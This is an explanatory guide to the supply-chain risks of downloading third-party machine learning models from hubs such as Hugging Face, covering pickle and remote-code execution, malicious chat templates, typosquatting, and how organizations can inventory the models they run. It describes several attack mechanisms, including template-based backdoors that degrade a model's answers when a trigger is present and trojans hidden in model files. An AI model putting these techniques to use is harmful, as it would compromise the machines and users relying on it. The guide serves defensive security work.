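# How organizations can safely adopt and run machine learning models made by others

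## What a downloaded model contains and how it can cause harm

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through example data. Training a large model takes more computing power and data than most organizations have, so many of them download one that someone else has trained and run it on their own machines. These third-party models usually come from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The company Hugging Face owns the largest hub and says it hosts over two million models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a count of 3,273,389 public model repositories there, from a November 2026 scan for the security research group Malspark.

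Downloading a model is like installing software from a stranger. The files can include code that runs as soon as the model loads, and the publisher can change them after an organization has approved them. The model can also behave badly in ways that no inspection of the files would reveal. How much these risks apply to a given model depends on which files it comes with and what the loading software does with each.

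### The files in a model repository

A hub stores each model in a model repository, a version-controlled folder that records every change to its contents. A typical repository for a language model holds most of the following.

| File | What it holds | Data or code |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Settings such as the model type, the number of layers and the vocabulary size | Data, but entries in it can send the loading software to Python files or to another repository |
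| `model.safetensors` | The learned numbers, or weights | Data |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | The weights in pickle format | Can run code when opened |
| `tokenizer.json` and similar | The vocabulary and rules for turning text into numbers | Data |
| `chat_template.jinja` | A template that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | A small program that runs on every conversation |
| `modeling_*.py`, `configuration_*.py`, `tokenizer.py` | Python code that defines an unusual model or tokenizer | Code, which runs if the user allows it |
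| `README.md` | The publisher's description of the model | Text, though readers often copy the sample code in it |

A checkpoint is a file that stores a model's weights. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, saves checkpoints by default in pickle, Python's general storage format. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the stored object. Some instructions import a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. An attacker cannot put a new function into a pickle, but can import Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any program given to it as a string. In Hugging Face's demonstration, loading the doctored file prints a taunt and then returns the original data intact, so a victim would see that the file had loaded successfully.

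Safetensors is a weight format that stores only arrays of numbers and a header describing them. It contains no instructions, so Python has nothing to execute when it opens the file. According to Hugging Face, the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format. A safetensors file does not define the model's structure, which comes from the loading library if it already supports that type of model, and otherwise from Python files in the repository. Converting a pickle to safetensors removes the pickle risk but leaves those Python files in place.

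A model stored in a data format can still be unsafe to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined frameworks that advertise safe loading of complete models, including their structure, and reported six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular framework. These findings show that the software reading a harmless-looking file can be vulnerable. They do not show a flaw in safetensors, because the study tested formats that rebuild an entire model from a description.

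Remote code consists of Python files in a model repository that the loading library runs on the user's machine. A team that invents a new kind of layer has to publish the code for it, or every user would have to write it again. Once loaded, remote code has the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed around 45,000 repositories with such code.

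The chat template is easy to overlook because it looks like formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most templates use Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. A flaw disclosed in 2024 in one popular package, llama-cpp-python, let a template run code on the host. Running the template in a sandbox, a restricted environment, prevents this, but it doesn't stop a template from quietly adding instructions to the model's input, since templates add text in normal use. Many people never see the template as a separate file because GGUF, the common format for compressed models that run on modest hardware, packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Community members, rather than the original developers, make most of these compressed versions, which gives a stranger an opportunity to change the template.

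### One load call, step by step

A hypothetical 40-person research group wants to use a particular 8-billion-parameter language model for experiments and, if those go well, for a customer-facing service. Parameters are the learned numbers, and at two bytes each this model's take up about 16 gigabytes. The repository holds the weights as a pickle checkpoint, with no safetensors copy, and a custom modeling file that defines the architecture. A researcher runs one line of Python that calls `from_pretrained`, the standard loading function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, with the model's name and the setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

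1. The library looks up the name on the hub and requests the files at some revision, meaning a version of the repository. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* gives the default as `main`, a branch that can change from one day to the next. The group is relying on the name belonging to the publisher it has in mind, and on `main` still holding the files it expects. If the machine has a cached copy, the group is also relying on everyone who could have written to that cache.

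2. The library reads `config.json` and chooses the Python class for the model. For a custom architecture the file contains an `auto_map` entry that names the class to load. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that this entry can include a repository name, so the code may come from a repository other than the one the researcher typed.

3. Because the researcher set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the modeling file and imports it, which runs it with the researcher's own permissions. The setting is off by default, and Hugging Face advises turning it on only for trusted repositories whose code the user has read.

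4. The modeling file builds the model's skeleton, with layers of the right shapes and no learned values in them yet.

5. The library opens the checkpoint and copies the numbers into the skeleton. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it uses safetensors where the repository offers it. Here it has to open the pickle. Hugging Face's *Models* lists a setting, `weights_only`, that is on by default and limits what a pickle may load to arrays and simple types. The group relies on that restriction holding. It also relies on the numbers being the ones the publisher trained, which would be true of any format.

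6. A second call loads the tokenizer and the chat template. Per Hugging Face, the template applies every time the application formats a conversation through the tokenizer, so the group goes on relying on it for as long as the model is in use.

Code from the repository runs at step 3, before the library reads any weights, so scanning the checkpoint afterwards is too late. For the same reason, an attacker doesn't need a real model. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an account publishing fake models whose `auto_map` entries pointed to a program for stealing credentials. One of them was named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a later upload from the same account contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub.

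The settings that block outside code can fail. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws that Zafran Labs researchers found in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, audio and video models. The library checked for custom code after one request to the hub, then downloaded the full set of files with a second. In one flaw, an attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could get code past the check. In another, a file named `None.py` passed the check. All three flaws could let code run on the machine of a user who had left `trust_remote_code` off. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed them. A group that relies on this setting therefore also needs to keep the library up to date, and has reason to limit what the loading process can access in case the setting fails.

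### Four ways a load goes wrong

The most direct failure is that code from the model runs on the host, which either the pickle or the modeling file in the example could cause. Siddiq and colleagues list remote shells, keyloggers and data theft among the possible payloads. The damage depends on the process's execution authority, meaning how much harm it could do with its access and credentials. Loading the model on a laptop that holds cloud keys and a hub login exposes both. Hub scanners catch some malicious code, but Hugging Face describes its own pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof", and ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models with malicious pickle code that the hub had not flagged.

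The files an organization downloads can differ from the ones somebody reviewed. Düzgün's scan found two GGUF models, published by an account called Mir2k, with a Windows remote-access trojan attached after the last block of weights, where the software that runs models never reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that on 26 November a new chat template made the model open every reply with a command that unpacks and starts the trojan. Anyone who reviewed only the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A thief who has taken over a reputable publisher's account can also change the files, as can someone who tampers with a mirror or cache between the hub and the user. The basic tool against all of these is a content hash, a short value computed from a file's bytes that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes show that two files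 are identical, but not that the original was safe.

Düzgün found five malicious models among more than three million repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. These downloads did not necessarily cause infections, although the article's title calls them victims. The Mir2k command did damage only if the user ran it, and copies from before 26 November lacked the command. Five is the minimum number of malicious models, because a scan detects only the tricks it was designed to find.

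A model's name can lead users to the wrong publisher. An attacker can copy a good model, add a payload and upload the result under a similar name as an improved version. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports that Mir2k drew downloads by claiming the names of popular models. Users can also be redirected without noticing, through a configuration file that points to a second repository. These pointers are common and nearly always innocent, so refusing every model that has one would mostly exclude harmless models. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, collected 150,000 repositories and used simple rules to flag 35,761 of them for such pointers, along with thousands more for suspicious file paths and web addresses. They examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories closely and judged two malicious.

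A model can behave badly even when its files contain no malicious code. Without any attacker being involved, it may be poor at the organization's task or comply with requests that a customer service tool should refuse. Someone may also have deliberately trained a backdoor into it, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are ordinary numbers in an ordinary file.

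Fogel and colleagues got a similar effect by altering the template and leaving the weights unchanged. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while accuracy on questions without it did not measurably change. The hub's automated scans passed the altered files. Comparing the template with the original developer's version reveals the change, but chatting with the model probably won't.

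No single control covers all four. The controls below include an allowlist, which is a list of publishers, models or versions that people may use, with everything else blocked, and an internal registry, which is the organization's own store of approved models.

| Failure | Main controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs on the host | Refuse or review remote code; convert pickle to safetensors; load in an isolated process with few permissions | Flaws in the loading software, or in the isolation |
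| Files differ from those reviewed | Request one fixed version; compare content hashes | Harm that was already in the reviewed files |
| Name leads to the wrong publisher | Allowlist; internal registry | A trusted publisher whose account an attacker has taken over |
| Bad behavior from clean files | Acceptance test, a fixed set of behavioral checks with pass marks | A backdoor whose trigger the test does not include |

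The research group faces all four, though not equally at each stage. During experiments, the model runs on the researchers' own machines, next to their credentials and unpublished data, and two of the files in the repository can run code there. A wrong or strange answer does little harm at this stage because a researcher is reading the output. The model's behavior matters far more once it is serving customers, because nobody reads most of the output before it reaches them. The service also reloads the model whenever a new server starts. If the code still specifies `main`, that server will fetch whatever the publisher has put there by then.

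## How practitioners choose and check models in practice

In the example above, nobody told the researcher which model to pick or what to check before loading it. Researchers have studied how people make these decisions without such guidance, using interviews, surveys, forum posts and measurements of the Hugging Face hub. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals who are active on Hugging Face, so it is better evidence of people's habits than of how many organizations share them.

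### From search to deployment

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). They contacted the top 50 model contributors with paid accounts and the top 50 without, so the 12 were unusually experienced. Seven worked in small organizations. Hugging Face hosted about 60,000 models at the time, roughly a fiftieth of its present number.

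The participants described similar ways of working, which the researchers combined into four stages:

1. *Deciding whether to reuse a model at all.* Engineers set out the inputs, outputs, speed, size and license they need. Three participants reused models because they lacked the computing power to do otherwise.
2. *Selecting a model.* They search for an architecture that suits the task, usually on a hub, and then choose among the models that implement it. All 12 preferred models from a hub to research code on GitHub, mainly because hub models are easier to run.
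3. *Evaluating it.* They download a few candidates, fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), test them and compare the results. A poor result sends them back to an earlier stage.
4. *Deploying it.* They find out whether the model fits the available hardware and whether the documentation explains how to run it there.

No stage includes inspecting the files or code. An organization could add an inspection just before deployment, but by then its engineers have already loaded several candidates during evaluation, probably on machines that hold their credentials. A control against code that runs at load time has to come before the third stage. It also has to be quick, because engineers will discard most of the models they try.

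Most participants looked at popularity when choosing between similar models. One said that many downloads made a model a good starting point, and another took popularity as a sign of maintenance and quality. Other people have probably got a popular model running, but they may not have read its code. At the time, the ninth most downloaded model on the hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month but no model card, the page where a publisher describes a model.

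Participants also valued three attributes that matter more for models than for ordinary software:

- *Provenance* is how well a user can trace where a model came from, including its training data, its architecture and the logs of its training.
- *Reproducibility* is whether a user can get the accuracy and speed that the publisher reported.
- *Portability* is how easily a user can move the model to other hardware or another application.

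Provenance comes closest to a security concern, but participants mostly wanted it for practical reasons. For example, several asked for details of the training data because publishers process data differently, and users can't compare their models without those details.

Ten of the 12 practitioners complained about missing information, such as training data or license terms. Nine said that a model's actual accuracy or speed often differed from the publisher's claims, and two of them had sometimes failed to reproduce a publisher's results even when they followed its instructions and used the same hardware. Only three raised security or privacy risks. The other nine may still have worried about security, but poor documentation and unreliable claims were more familiar problems. Engineers' distrust of published results helps an organization that wants to introduce acceptance tests, because those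 who distrust them already run their own tests.

Jiang and colleagues then measured how much of the information users wanted was on the hub, using an August 2022 copy of 63,182 model repositories. They judged documentation missing or inadequate for 80% of models. Of 6,243 organizations, 199 (3.19%) had a verified badge, which shows that the organization controls a particular web domain. Only 132 repositories (0.21%) had signed commits, which let a user confirm who made a change. These figures are four years old, so current rates may differ. Users may have relied on popularity because every model had a download count and most lacked stronger evidence.

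### What people read into a name

Users also learn a lot from a model's name. For example, `bert-base-uncased` includes the architecture (BERT), the size (base) and an indication that the model ignores capital letters. In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2025) emailed 2,213 Hugging Face users about naming and received 108 usable responses (4.9%). They also used a language model to break down the names of 14,296 models with more than 50 downloads. About 85% of the names included the architecture. Only 11% included a version, although 52 of the 108 respondents wanted one. Two colleagues who use the same name for a model may therefore mean different versions.

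The researchers asked how people would notice that a name was wrong, and 52 answered. Thirty-six read the information that comes with the model, such as the model card or `config.json`, and 24 inspected the model itself, for example by running it on sample data. Eleven looked at outside sources such as papers and discussion forums. (Some did more than one of these.)

These checks are good at catching honest mistakes. NVIDIA listed the wrong model class for its speech recognition model Parakeet, and users lost time working out why it wouldn't load properly. The checks are much weaker against an attacker, who writes the name, model card and configuration and can make all three agree. Testing the model by running it is too late if loading it runs malicious code. Only the outside sources are independent of the publisher, and practitioners used them least.

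Jiang and colleagues built a tool, DARA, that predicts a model's type from the structure of its layers and compares the prediction with the label. It identified the broad type more than 90% of the time, but the exact architecture only 72% of the time. It can expose a model mislabeled as a Llama, but it would not detect a malicious file packaged with a real one. DARA has to load a model's weights, so an organization would need to run it in isolation when checking untrusted models.

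### Look-alike names

Typosquatting means publishing something under a name that people will mistake for a well-known one. In 2025 researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 possible squatters, about one in 650. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. The researchers also found that 302 of 127,011 organizations had look-alike names, and judged that about 15 of the 302 (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent.

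So most look-alike names were not shown to be harmful, and a rule that blocked them all would mainly block harmless models. The study may also have missed some attackers, because it compared models only with the top 100. It would probably not have caught an impostor copying a specialist medical model or a newly released one.

Deciding what counts as a look-alike name is difficult. According to *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on ordinary software packages, existing detection methods raise many false alarms. One such method is Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. On a model hub, it can flag legitimate models and miss malicious ones. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B are one character apart, and both are genuine Meta models of different sizes. The credential-stealing "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" from the previous section is six characters away from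 the model it imitated. Its name looks plausible because people often publish tuned versions of other people's models and name them this way.

An attacker can also imitate the publisher. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes an organization called `facebook-llama` whose repositories ran malicious code. The name has no misspelling to notice, and although a missing badge might warn someone browsing the website, a researcher who pastes the name into a script won't see the page.

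A model's exact name does not guarantee who published it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a publisher deletes or transfers its account, an attacker can register the abandoned name and recreate the model's original path. Any script that requests the model by name alone would then fetch the attacker's version. An allowlist of exact names protects people from look-alikes, but it helps against this attack only if it also records which version the organization approved.

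### Confusion about remote code

Under 2% of Hugging Face models come with custom code, but these models cause their users a lot of trouble. Siddiq and colleagues collected public posts about `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, `trust_repo`. A GitHub search alone returned more than 13,000 issues (bug reports and requests) and 4,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), so they kept only those with a search term in the title. Two researchers then separately judged which posts were relevant. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

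That left 612 posts, which they sorted into six kinds of concern. The right-hand column below is an inference from the posts.

| Concern | What developers reported | What a control has to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The setting gets lost between one library and another; managed hosting services refuse remote code; library versions clash | A model that works on a laptop may fail in production |
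| Wish to avoid remote code | Some leaderboards forbid it; developers edit model files or patch the library to get around it | People who meet a bare refusal will build their own workaround |
| Official support | Requests to add a model's code to the main library; worry about long-term maintenance | Many users would gladly take a version that needs no remote code |
| Misconceptions | Confusion about what the setting does | Individuals may turn it on without knowing what they are allowing |
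| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code; uncertainty about which files run | Reviewers need a list of the files that will run |
| Usability | Unhelpful errors; uncertainty about where to put the setting | An error message should tell the user what to do next |

Some of the misconceptions are dangerous. The setting lets the repository's Python files run, but many users thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with the revision, believing that choosing a revision turned trust on or that turning trust on fixed the revision. Someone who believed the latter could run a stranger's code while wrongly thinking it couldn't change.

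A developer who copies a repository and edits its files as a workaround has a private version that no longer matches the publisher's hashes and won't receive the publisher's fixes. An organization that bans remote code without offering an alternative should expect more of these copies, which will be harder to find than the originals.

About 85% of the 612 posts were issues and pull requests, so they mostly reflect people who build or repair software. A researcher who pastes in a line with `trust_remote_code=True` and finds that it works has no reason to post. The group that doesn't post may well be larger, and these posts can't show what its members believe.

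### Trust in settings and scanners

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners through social media and direct contact, without telling them the study was about security. 62 people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each saw short loading scripts that differed in a single setting and rated how comfortable they would be running them, from 1 to 10.

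| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code running, off | Worried about code running, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the Keras effect was large. The same people rated both versions, so a sample of 53 is enough to show the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, because seeing two scripts that differ by one word draws more attention to that word than daily work does. Comfort ratings also don't record what people did.

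Respondents had reason to feel safer with `safe_mode` on because it blocks some attacks, but the same researchers had found ways to bypass it. The effect was smaller for `weights_only`, possibly because its name doesn't imply safety. Respondents also knew they would have to get the model's code separately.

Hubs had a similar effect. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub, such as Hugging Face, that scans its files. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their own exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission. The hub marked two of them "Safe". Both used Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that none of the hub's scanners supported. The hub also marked a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because it contained a type of layer that can carry code. Organizations can use these labels as one input, but they need to tell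 staff that "Safe" may mean only that no scanner recognized the file.

Many people also appear to run old software. After Keras released a version with critical security patches, releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. Digregorio and colleagues don't treat this as proof that people use outdated versions, and automated installations may account for some of the downloads. Still, an organization that relies on a library's safe defaults should check which version people have installed.

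### How many organizations vet models

None of these researchers tried to count how many organizations vet the models they download, and they couldn't have estimated the number from their samples. They reached prolific publishers, people who replied to an email or a social media post, and developers who had already run into trouble. Organizations whose staff use models but never publish or post about them would rarely appear in these samples.

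Small studies are still useful for finding out what people do and why. Jiang and colleagues heard no new themes after the seventh of their 12 interviews, which is some evidence that they had found the main ones among users of this kind. Percentages from so few interviews are unreliable, though. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, three people mentioning security would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

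Security companies are the other main source of evidence, and they have products to sell. Protect AI sells model scanning, and one of its scanners runs on Hugging Face. Unit 42 ends its summary by recommending its company's own security assessments. Case reports from these companies can show that an attack is possible, and other people can often check the details. But the reports aren't good evidence of how common attacks are, because the companies looked for attacks and published the ones they found.

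A vendor's survey of how many companies vet models would call for even more caution, because the respondents might be customers or people already interested in security. The results would also depend heavily on how the survey defined vetting, since one company might say it vets models because someone reads the model card, and another because it scans every file and reviews the code. Readers would need to know, too, whether the check happened before anyone loaded the model.

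The 40-person research group can get a better number for itself by listing the models on its machines and counting how many of them someone checked before loading them for the first time.

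## Finding the models already in use

To list the models it uses, an organization has to look in several places. A model in a researcher's notebook leaves traces in network logs, in code and on a laptop's disk, but one inside a purchased product may leave none of these.

### Network logs

A computer looks up a website's address before connecting to it, and many organizations log these lookups (DNS logs). Searching the logs for `huggingface.co`, `hf.co` and `ollama.com` shows which machines have contacted a source of models. The search can turn up users whom nobody associated with machine learning. Netskope, a network security company, reported in 2025 that people downloaded from Hugging Face at 67% of organizations and that 33% used Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. These figures presumably describe Netskope's own customers.

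DNS logs show which site a machine looked up, but not which model someone downloaded from it. Encryption hides the rest of the address, so only a proxy that decrypts traffic can record the repository. The amount of data transferred helps show whether someone downloaded a model at all. A machine that received 16 gigabytes from a model hub very probably did, while a few hundred kilobytes may mean that someone read a model card. Searching the logs misses downloads older than the logs, downloads over a home connection and files that a colleague passed on. The search costs little where logs already exist, but decrypting traffic costs much more and staff may object to it.

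### Code search

A code search checks the organization's code for load calls such as `from_pretrained`, and often finds the model's name and the project that uses it. The search has to cover more than one function because each library has its own. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compiled 355 combinations of import and load call across 26 Python libraries. They read 383 of the matching files by hand and rejected 73 (19%). Some had the call inside a comment or used a function with the same name, such as `load()`, from another package. Others were demonstration scripts or copies of outside packages. Dropping the demonstrations made sense for a study of which models a project depends on, but a security inventory should keep them, because anyone who ran one loaded the model.

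The call that loads a model doesn't always name it. The name may be in a variable or configuration file, or the user may type it when starting the program. *PeaTMOSS* (2024), a dataset of open-source projects, has 28,575 repositories that load models, but only 15,129 of them (53%) could be linked to particular models. Banyongrakkul and colleagues improved on that method by following names through variables and adding filters. On their 383 files, this found 64% more of the relevant ones and cut false positives by 52%.

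Searching source code can find many models that documentation omits. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, studied 401 popular open-source projects and found that 59% named their models only in source code. Only 12% specified a version, so a code search usually won't show which commit of a model is in use.

Sorting the results takes most of the work. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) reports an average of 29 load calls per system, many of them for components that work together, such as an encoder and its decoder. Endor Labs sells a scanner that does the pattern matching, but someone still has to decide which results matter. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects tend to add models rather than replace them, so old calls also accumulate. The search misses notebooks that nobody committed to a shared repository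 and desktop programs that run models without any code from the user.

### Files on laptops and servers

A file search looks for large files with endings such as `.safetensors`, `.gguf`, `.bin` and `.pt`, and for the folders that model programs create. It finds models even if no one wrote code to load them. *From Discovery to Defense*, by Splunk, which sells log-search software, lists folders such as `~/.ollama` and `~/.cache/lm-studio`, and the network ports that model programs open (11434 for Ollama). Ready-made searches need testing before use. One Splunk search looks for an application called Jan by matching any program with "jan" in its path, which would include every program that a user called Janet starts from her own folder.

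Models run with Ollama are particularly easy to trace. According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), Ollama names each stored model file after its SHA-256 content hash and keeps a manifest listing the files that make up each model. A file that matches a manifest proves that the model was on the machine. Ollama's server log can also show when someone loaded it. If detailed logging is on, the log may also contain users' prompts and the model's replies, which an inventory doesn't need.

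The search misses personal computers, external drives and anything a user has deleted. It requires either software that can search every machine remotely or a script that each person agrees to run.

### What the Hugging Face cache records

The most useful folder is usually the local cache where Hugging Face's libraries keep their downloads. Other software uses the same layout, including recent versions of llama.cpp, a program for running GGUF files. This example, shortened from Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, shows one model:

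```
~/.cache/huggingface/hub/
└── models--julien-c--EsperBERTo-small/
    ├── refs/main          (contains bbc77c81...)
    ├── snapshots/
    │   ├── 2439f60e.../   README.md, pytorch_model.bin
    │   └── bbc77c81.../   README.md, pytorch_model.bin
    └── blobs/
        ├── 403450e2...    (the weights)
        ├── 7cb18dc9...    (the newer README)
        └── d7edf6bd...    (the older README)
```

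The folder name gives the publisher, `julien-c`, and the repository, `EsperBERTo-small`. Each folder under `snapshots` is a commit the machine has downloaded, and `refs/main` contains the commit that `main` pointed to when the machine last downloaded the model under that name. Files in `snapshots` link to their contents in `blobs`. Here both commits link to the same weights, and only the README changed between them.

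Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes `scan_cache_dir`, a function that lists every cached repository and commit. It scans the default cache unless given another path, so an administrator has to run it for each account and check whether the setting `HF_HOME` or `HF_HUB_CACHE` has changed the cache's location.

People may no longer use a model that is in the cache. The cache also doesn't include models that people fetched with a web browser or Git. A blob's name comes from the hub, so someone could later alter the file without changing its name. For weights, recomputing the SHA-256 hash exposes this. On Windows machines that don't support links, the cache has no `blobs` folder and puts the files straight into `snapshots`, so the search has to compute the hashes.

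### Matching a file to its public original

Suppose the group finds a file called `final_v2.bin` on a shared server. To learn where it came from, someone can compute its SHA-256 hash and compare it with the hash of a public file. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that the hub can return a file's commit and identifier, which for large files is the SHA-256 hash. The request needs the address of a particular file, so it can confirm a guess but not search the whole hub. The size of `final_v2.bin` and any `config.json` beside it can suggest which public files to check.

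A match identifies the original. A mismatch doesn't rule that original out, because someone may have modified the file since downloading it:

- *Fine-tuning* changes the learned numbers. The best remaining evidence is the training script, the configuration and the memory of whoever did the work.
- *Quantization* stores the numbers with less precision so that the model takes up less memory. Repeating the process on a suspected original, with the same tool and settings, may reproduce the file.
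- *Conversion* from pickle to safetensors can keep every number but arranges the bytes differently. Someone can open both files in isolation and compare the numbers directly.

Mismatches will be common, since Yasmin and colleagues found that projects adapted models far more often than they used them unchanged. But the original may still be in a cache, and some fine-tuning methods don't alter the original weights and save only a small add-on file.

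### Container images and cloud accounts

A container image packages a program with the software it needs, and servers start identical copies from it. Scanning images finds models that developers built into them but misses models that a program downloads when it starts. The research group's customer service downloads its model this way, so a scan of its image would find nothing. A code search would find the call that loads the model.

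Cloud providers can also list what runs in an organization's accounts. Amazon Web Services' *AI Inventory in Security Hub* describes a tool that covers both Amazon's own AI services and models that customers run on rented machines. To find customer-run models, it looks for Hugging Face and Ollama models in their default cache folders and in any other folders the customer has configured. It covers virtual machines and stored container images but not other kinds of computing, and it doesn't link an image to the machine running it. It also leaves out detections below a confidence threshold, which reduces false alarms but also hides doubtful cases.

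The customer must turn on another scanning service to find self-hosted models. Even then, the tool won't cover accounts that researchers opened with personal credit cards. Checking expense claims may be the quickest way to find those.

### Questions to vendors

A transcription tool or document search product may contain a third-party model that the customer can't see. The customer can ask the vendor which models the product contains, who published them, which commit of each it uses and whether the vendor has modified them. The customer should also ask whether the vendor will give notice before changing models.

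These questions can uncover models that no technical search would find, but the answers are only as good as the vendor's own records. A vendor may refuse to answer, or may have bought the component from someone else and not know what it contains. Asking mostly requires staff time and waiting. It makes sense to start with products that handle sensitive data, and to ask before renewing a contract, when the vendor has the most reason to reply.

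### The minimum record

Each model needs one record per commit in use. The example entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `assistant-8b` | Cache folder or load call |
| Publisher | `example-lab` on Hugging Face | Cache folder or load call |
| Commit | The full 40-character value | `snapshots` folder |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of every weight and code file | Computed from the files |
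| License | Apache 2.0 | Repository at that commit |
| Owner | A named researcher | Asking |
| Where it runs | Two laptops, one server, the customer service | All the searches |
| Derived from it | A fine-tuned version and a quantized copy of that version | Asking; training scripts |

Automated tools fill in only part of a model's record. AWS's example of a model identifier includes the publisher and name, but no commit. If nobody knows an entry, the record should say "unknown", because a plausible guess could mislead someone searching for affected machines in an emergency. The entry for a fine-tuned model's original is hard to fill in later, because the two models have different hashes.

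### Estimating what the searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many models both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count unreported cases of disease. Suppose the group runs a code search and a file search in the same week and counts distinct repositories:

| | File search found it | File search missed it |
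|---|---|---|
| Code search found it | 12 | 6 |
| Code search missed it | 18 | Unknown |

The two searches found 36 models between them. The code search found 18, including 12 of the 30 that the file search found, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the group's models, the group has 45, and both searches missed nine. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses the same calculation to estimate unrecorded deaths. It multiplies the numbers of deaths found in only one list and divides by the number found in both. For the models, that is 6 (code search only) × 18 (file search only) ÷ 12 (both) = 9.

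With numbers this small, a correction reduces the bias. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, in which L1 and L2 are the totals from each list and a is the overlap:

N = (L1 + 1)(L2 + 1) ÷ (a + 1) − 1

For the group, N = 19 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 44. The two searches together found 36 models, so they missed about eight. The 95% confidence interval for N runs from 34 to 54, so they could have missed anywhere from none to about 18.

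The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a model found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. That is doubtful here, because running a load call usually puts the model in the cache. Models in the code are therefore more likely than others to be on disk, which makes the estimate too low. If the code search found only 20% of the models that the file search missed, the six it found would imply that the file search missed 30. Both searches would then have missed 24 models, and the total would be 60. The interval of 34 to 54 doesn't allow for this error.

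With only two lists, the group can't tell how dependent they are on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. Lists that are nearly copies of each other don't count as separate. The Bohol researchers merged two closely linked sets of official records before comparing them with church records, and the group should likewise treat a cache scan and a search by file type as one list.

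The method also assumes that no models are added or removed between searches and that each search is equally likely to find any model. Neither search can find a model on a personal laptop, so the estimate leaves it out. Load calls with unclear model names need resolving first, or they will be counted as models that only the code search found.

### Amnesty or punishment

Staff could provide a third list, if they are willing to declare what they use. *Shadow IT*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on technology that staff use without approval, argues against punishment. If an organization blames people, their colleagues will be reluctant to mention their own unapproved tools, and the organization will know even less than before. The Australian government's *Manage unapproved AI use* adds that people may hide their use of AI because they fear looking lazy or less capable.

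In September 2026 the NCSC gave similar advice about AI, recommending that organizations reduce unapproved use rather than try to eliminate it, since they can't block every tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure doesn't measure how many people download models, but it suggests unapproved use is too common to handle mainly through discipline.

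There is still a case for penalties, because a permanent amnesty gives people no reason to register a model until someone asks, and people will stop following a rule that nobody enforces. A time limit on the amnesty would solve most of this problem. The group could announce that anyone who declares a model within four weeks will face no discipline for having downloaded it, and may keep using it during the review unless it poses an immediate danger. After the four weeks, the normal rules would apply. The group should also tell staff that a file search will follow, though some may respond by deleting files, which could destroy the evidence of where a fine-tuned model came from.

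The form can be limited to the model's name, where it runs, what the person has built from it and why they needed it. Knowing why people needed a model helps the group decide which models to review first. If five people have separately downloaded the same transcription model, approving one version of it would probably do more good than telling all five to stop.

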